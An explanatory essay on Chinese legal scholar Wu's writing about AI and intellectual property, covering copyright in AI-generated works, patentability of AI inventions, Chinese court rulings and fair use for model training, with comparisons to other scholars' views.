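Wu turned to artificial intelligence in his mid-sixties, after years of writing about how new technology affects intellectual property law. In his survey for Baba (馬場) and colleagues, published in 2010, he named the internet and genetic engineering as the technologies that most influenced the law, and described four kinds of strain they put on it.

New technology creates new things to protect. Copyright began with printed works and had to expand to cover electronic and then online ones, and patents came to cover gene technology. New technology also leads to new rights, such as the right to control distribution over the internet. It gives people new ways to use protected material, so the law has to decide, for instance, when an internet company is liable for its customers' piracy. It also changes ideas about what deserves protection. Genetics, for example,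 blurred the line between inventions, which can be patented, and discoveries, which cannot.

New rights do not always help the people they are meant for. In 2001, China issued special rules for computer chip layouts. Wu cites scholars who found that the rules met international standards but that owners of chip designs had little interest in them. This is a good reason to be careful about creating a new right for the products of AI.

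Wu returned to the subject in his December 2015 interview with 中国政府网, the government's website. Asked about online infringement, he borrowed Dickens's line about the best and the worst of times. He said the internet carried information across borders more easily than ever but had upset the balance between the people who create, distribute and use works. He then listed cloud computing, big data, platform businesses and the mobile internet as technologies that raised new questions for lawyers. The list did not include AI, but he was publishing on it within two years.

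### The rush of 2017

In July 2017 the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set out China's strategic goals for AI and how to reach them, according to Ding's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025). The government called AI a disruptive technology that might change employment, strain law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. Legal scholars could easily read this as an invitation to work on these problems.

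They were also encouraged that year when a program beat the world's best Go player and Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice became the nominal author of a book of poems. Sun Zhanli (孙占利, 2018) recalls in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("On the legal personality of intelligent robots") that people called 2017 the year of AI. Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2019), a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, writes in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* that research on AI in criminal law grew explosively from 2017, perhaps because of the policy signal in the State Council's plan.

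Wu joined the discussion of AI law in 2017 with *人工智能时代的制度安排与法律规制* ("Institutional arrangements and legal regulation in the age of AI"), published in the journal *法律科学*. Its title covers far more than intellectual property, but the papers that followed were mostly about his own field. In 2018 he wrote with Zhang Ping and Zhang Xiaojin on the challenge AI poses to the legal protection of intellectual property. He then published two papers with matching titles, on the questions that AI-generated inventions raise for patent law (2019) and that AI-generated works raise for copyright (2020).

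Suppose an AI system proposes a new material for batteries. To be patented, the material must be new, useful and inventive, meaning not obvious to a skilled person in the field. Novelty and usefulness are no harder to check than before, but inventiveness is harder because far more materials become obvious if every skilled chemist has the same AI system. Zhang Yang (张洋, 2020), then a postdoctoral researcher at ZUEL, concluded in *论人工智能发明可专利性的法律标准* that examiners could solve the problems with all three tests within the existing patent system. That does not settle whom the application should name as the inventor when no person had the idea.

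### A machine that creates but cannot own

Wu's copyright paper, *人工智能生成作品的著作权法之问* (2020), is the better guide to his thinking on AI. In it, he divides machine writing into three stages and poses a separate legal question about each.

| Stage | Legal question | Wu's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People feed existing works into the system | Does this "machine reading" infringe copyright? | No, it is fair use |
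| The system learns and composes | Can a machine be an author? | It creates together with human authors |
| The system produces a text or picture | Does copyright protect the result? | Yes, but people or companies exercise the rights |

The second answer is the unusual one. Copyright law normally assumes that only people create, and Wu acknowledges that joint creation by "machine authors" and human ones departs from this assumption. Human co-authors normally share the copyright, but Wu gives the machine no share. The rights go to a natural person, or to a legal person such as a company, that took part in the creation or invested in it.

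For Wu, the word "author" describes how a text was produced and does not settle who owns it. Chinese law already separates authorship from ownership in some cases, such as when a company owns the copyright in a report its staff wrote. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a machine, an employee could have owned the copyright. Still, the separation lets Wu acknowledge the machine's contribution without giving it legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties.

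Other scholars have been more willing to consider legal personality for machines. Sun Zhanli thinks the law should treat early AI as a tool, but expects this to change if robots develop consciousness and can express their intentions. He suggests that autonomous robots might first hold particular rights, such as copyright, with the benefits in effect going to the public. Later, the law might treat a robot as a person through a legal fiction.

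Arguments for such a fiction usually start with companies, which can own property and be sued even though they are not human. Liu answers that a company acts only through the people who run it. When directors vote to dump waste in a river, they make the decision and the law attributes it to the firm. A robot that formed its own intentions, outside human control, would be different, so the existence of companies does not show that robots could also be legal persons.

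She also raises practical problems. A robot that owned a copyright would presumably have to be able to sue its developer for taking credit for its work. Someone would have to decide which of the many kinds of machine qualified, and whether an engineer needed a robot's consent before changing its program. Legal personality would not help accident victims either. The usual proposals for compensating them are compulsory insurance, as with cars, or a compensation fund, and people would pay for both. This objection seems decisive for now, because a robot with no property cannot pay damages, and making it liable could let its owner or manufacturer escape liability.

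Wu's position on ownership avoids all of these problems. Its weak point is the claim that AI output contains "personality elements". In continental European copyright theory, which influenced China's, a work expresses its author's personality. It is hard to see whose personality a machine-written weather report would express, unless it is that of the people who designed the system or told it what to write. In that case, they seem to be the authors and the machine seems to be their tool.

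### Who owns a picture made with prompts?

A woman might ask an image generator for a picture of a fishing boat at dawn and dislike the result. Over an evening, she might change the light, move the boat to the left, ask for a torn sail and reject thirty versions before keeping one. A travel company might then copy the picture for an advertisement.

Under Wu's approach, the picture is a work that she and the machine created together, and the rights belong to a person or company. She has a good claim because she took part in the creation. But Wu's formula also covers the firm that invested in building the generator, so a court would have to choose between them. In practice, the generator's terms of use would often determine who holds the rights.

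The Beijing Internet Court, which handles online disputes, decided a very similar case in November 2023. A man surnamed Li had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion and posted it on social media. A blogger surnamed Liu used it without asking to illustrate a poem. The court ruled that the picture was a work and that Li was its author, because he had used his own aesthetic judgment in choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the technical parameters and adjusting the picture until it satisfied him. It held that the model could not be an author because it was not a person, and that the model's designers were not authors because they had not taken part in making the picture. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

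The woman with the fishing boat would therefore probably win against the travel company under either approach, but for different reasons. The court treated the generator as a tool, like a camera, and did not need a machine co-author. This is simpler than Wu's account and fits existing law better, since it leaves one author who is also the owner.

The difference matters when people contribute less to the work. Suppose a company sets a system to produce a million pictures overnight from random words, and nobody looks at them. Under the court's reasoning, there is little or no human choice to protect, but under Wu's formula, a company that merely invested can hold the rights. It could then demand money from an illustrator whose drawing resembled one of the pictures, if it could show that the illustrator had copied it.

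Yu Wenwen (于雯雯, 2022) makes the best case against this in *再论人工智能生成内容在著作权法上的权益归属*. She argues that copyright exists to encourage natural persons to create, and that when human participation and control diminish, the output should belong to the public domain. For the million pictures, her answer seems better than Wu's. The system's builder can already charge for access and hold copyright in the software, and another layer of rights would restrict the public considerably while adding little encouragement. Wu's own theory of balance also tends to support her answer.

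| | Is the fishing-boat picture a work? | Who created it? | Who would own a million automatic pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Yes | The woman and the machine | Probably the company that invested |
| Beijing Internet Court, 2023 | Probably yes | The woman | Probably nobody |
| Yu Wenwen | Depends on how far she controlled it | The woman, if she controlled it | Nobody |
| Liu | No | Nobody, in copyright terms | Nobody |

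Before the 2023 ruling, Chinese courts had differed over whether AI-generated text could be a work. In April 2019 the same Beijing court heard a claim by the law firm Feilin against the internet company Baidu over a report that the firm had prepared with the help of a legal database. The firm won because its staff had written the text. But the court added that a report generated automatically by the software could not be a work, because only a natural person can create one. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen protected a stock market article by Dreamwriter, a program belonging to the internet company Tencent. Li Yu (李, 2023), in *中国におけるAI生成物の著作物性及び権利帰属に関する一考察*, calls this the first Chinese judgment to recognise an AI-generated text as a work. The Shenzhen court considered both the article's form and the process that produced it, and treated the article as Tencent's work.

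The Dreamwriter ruling reached a result close to Wu's, since it gave the rights to a company that organised and paid for the writing. It came about six months before his paper, so the paper cannot have influenced it. Li Yu would go further and let the holders of the training data own the rights, either alone or jointly with the others involved. This is fairer to the writers whose texts made the system possible, but it is hardly workable, because a modern system learns from the work of millions of people.

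Yang Yanchao (楊延超, 2022), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, objects to the idea of AI as a tool. In *人工知能と知的財産権の変革* he argues that AI can learn and decide for itself, so nobody can simply attribute its creations to its inventor. He expects intellectual property to become more about property and less about the author's personality. If he is right, Wu's willingness to give rights to investors will seem less odd over time.

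### Liu Yanhong and the false problem

Liu thinks most of this debate should not have happened. She complains that lawyers attach "AI" to old subjects, treat imaginary problems as real and offer policy proposals instead of careful legal reasoning. She does not name Wu in the text or the notes, but she calls copyright in AI output, his main subject, a false problem.

Some of the scholarship she criticizes is hard to defend. Scholars had discussed theft from cash machines as a problem of the "AI era", although China installed its first cash machine in 1987. Others built theories of robot responsibility on the death of a worker at a Volkswagen factory in 2015, which she regards as an ordinary industrial accident involving an automatic machine. She is scathing about Sophia, the talking robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in October 2017. Lawyers asked whether taking Sophia apart would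 be murder, although the citizenship was a publicity stunt.

She argues that a work, in copyright law, must be an original intellectual creation that expresses someone's thought or feeling. A machine assembles its poem from stored words and templates and understands neither love nor loneliness, so in her view the poem is not a work. She concludes that existing law already excludes it and that scholars have nothing to reform.

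The part about templates and stored words is a poor description of today's language models, which produce text that readers often cannot tell from a person's. The question was also less imaginary than she thought, because companies were already copying this material and suing over it. The Beijing court had ruled on Feilin's report five months before her article appeared, and the Shenzhen court ruled on Dreamwriter three months after it.

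Her argument also overlooks the woman with the fishing boat. If that woman is the author, the generator's lack of feeling matters no more than a camera's. Liu is more convincing when she says that AI has not overturned the basic concepts of law and that the task is to apply them to new situations. The courts in Beijing and Shenzhen did this by asking the old questions about originality and human choice, and neither needed to treat a machine as an author to decide its case. This counts against Wu's co-creation theory, though not against his view that copyright can protect the result.

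### Reading by machine

The dispute with more at stake now concerns the first of Wu's three stages. Developers train a model by copying huge numbers of texts and pictures, from which it learns patterns. Authors and publishers say this copying needs their permission. The issue brought Wu back to fair use, the subject of a book he wrote in the 1990s.

In 2020 Wu described machine reading as fair use. He was more careful in *数据信息分析合理性认定的版权规则* ("Copyright rules for judging whether data analysis is reasonable") (Wu 2024), where he writes that China's Copyright Law cannot yet exempt training from infringement and that the legislature should add a new type of fair use for data analysis. Commercial training was not on China's list of permitted uses in 2020 either, so his earlier claim is best read as an argument about how the law ought to treat training.

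Wu compares American fair use law, which gives judges several factors to weigh in each case, with the laws of other countries, which list the permitted uses. He finds that most modern systems combine a list with a general three-step test, which requires that the use fall within a special case, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. His proposed exception follows this model and would examine the purpose, manner and consequences of the use.

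He would add several safeguards to the exception. Owners could exclude their works by reserving their rights. Developers would disclose information about their data, a market would develop for licences to whole databases, and owners would receive suitable compensation. A newspaper that reserved its rights could make a developer negotiate for its archive. A blogger who did nothing would have to accept the copying but might receive a small payment.

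Wu also defended this middle course in a keynote speech, calling it "open conservatism" or "cautious revolutionism". He said that fair use is neither absolute nor necessarily free, and that users could pay a small amount. Fair use is ordinarily free, so what he describes is closer to a statutory licence, under which the law permits the use and the user pays a fee.

Two of his colleagues at ZUEL's Intellectual Property Research Center, Cao Xinming and Fan Ye (曹新明, 范晔, 2024), reject that kind of licence. They argue in *生成式人工智能数据训练的合理使用规则研究* that individual permission cannot work for such large amounts of data, and that a statutory licence would cost too much to negotiate and run. They prefer plain fair use. They would not amend the Copyright Law itself, because it allows exceptions made by regulation and the government could add one for training to its implementing regulations.

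Their route is much quicker, and their point about costs is a serious problem for Wu. If a model learns from a billion pages and the developer sets aside ten million yuan for the owners, each page earns one fen, a hundredth of a yuan, before subtracting the cost of finding its owner. Payment makes more sense for large collections such as newspaper archives, where one contract covers millions of pages. Wu's support for licensing databases fits those cases well. For scattered works by individual authors, the right to opt out that he proposes is probably worth more than the payment.

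### A general AI law

A separate question is whether China should have one law for AI as a whole. By 2024, scholars had published at least two complete drafts, one titled as an AI law and the other as a model law. Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024) discussed the prospects for such a law in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"). According to the journal's editors, most scholars by then favoured faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. None of the eight contributors came from ZUEL. Wu had led expert drafting on intellectual property, but there is no sign that he played a similar part in drafting an AI law.

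China had no general AI law by June 2026. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *二十一世紀* (*Twenty-First Century*), states that China has committed to more research on AI legislation and will go on to draft it. The essay also warns against building the law around a list of dangers, because AI systems differ greatly in their abilities and uses.

Meanwhile, the government regulates AI services one type at a time. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued provisional measures on AI services that imitate people and offer lasting emotional contact. According to a University of Cologne blog on AI regulation, these are the first national rules of their kind in the world, and the regulators were worried about users becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions.

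The Copyright Law governs the questions Wu has worked on most, such as who owns an AI-generated picture and whether a developer may copy a newspaper's archive. Neither these measures nor a general AI law would necessarily settle them.
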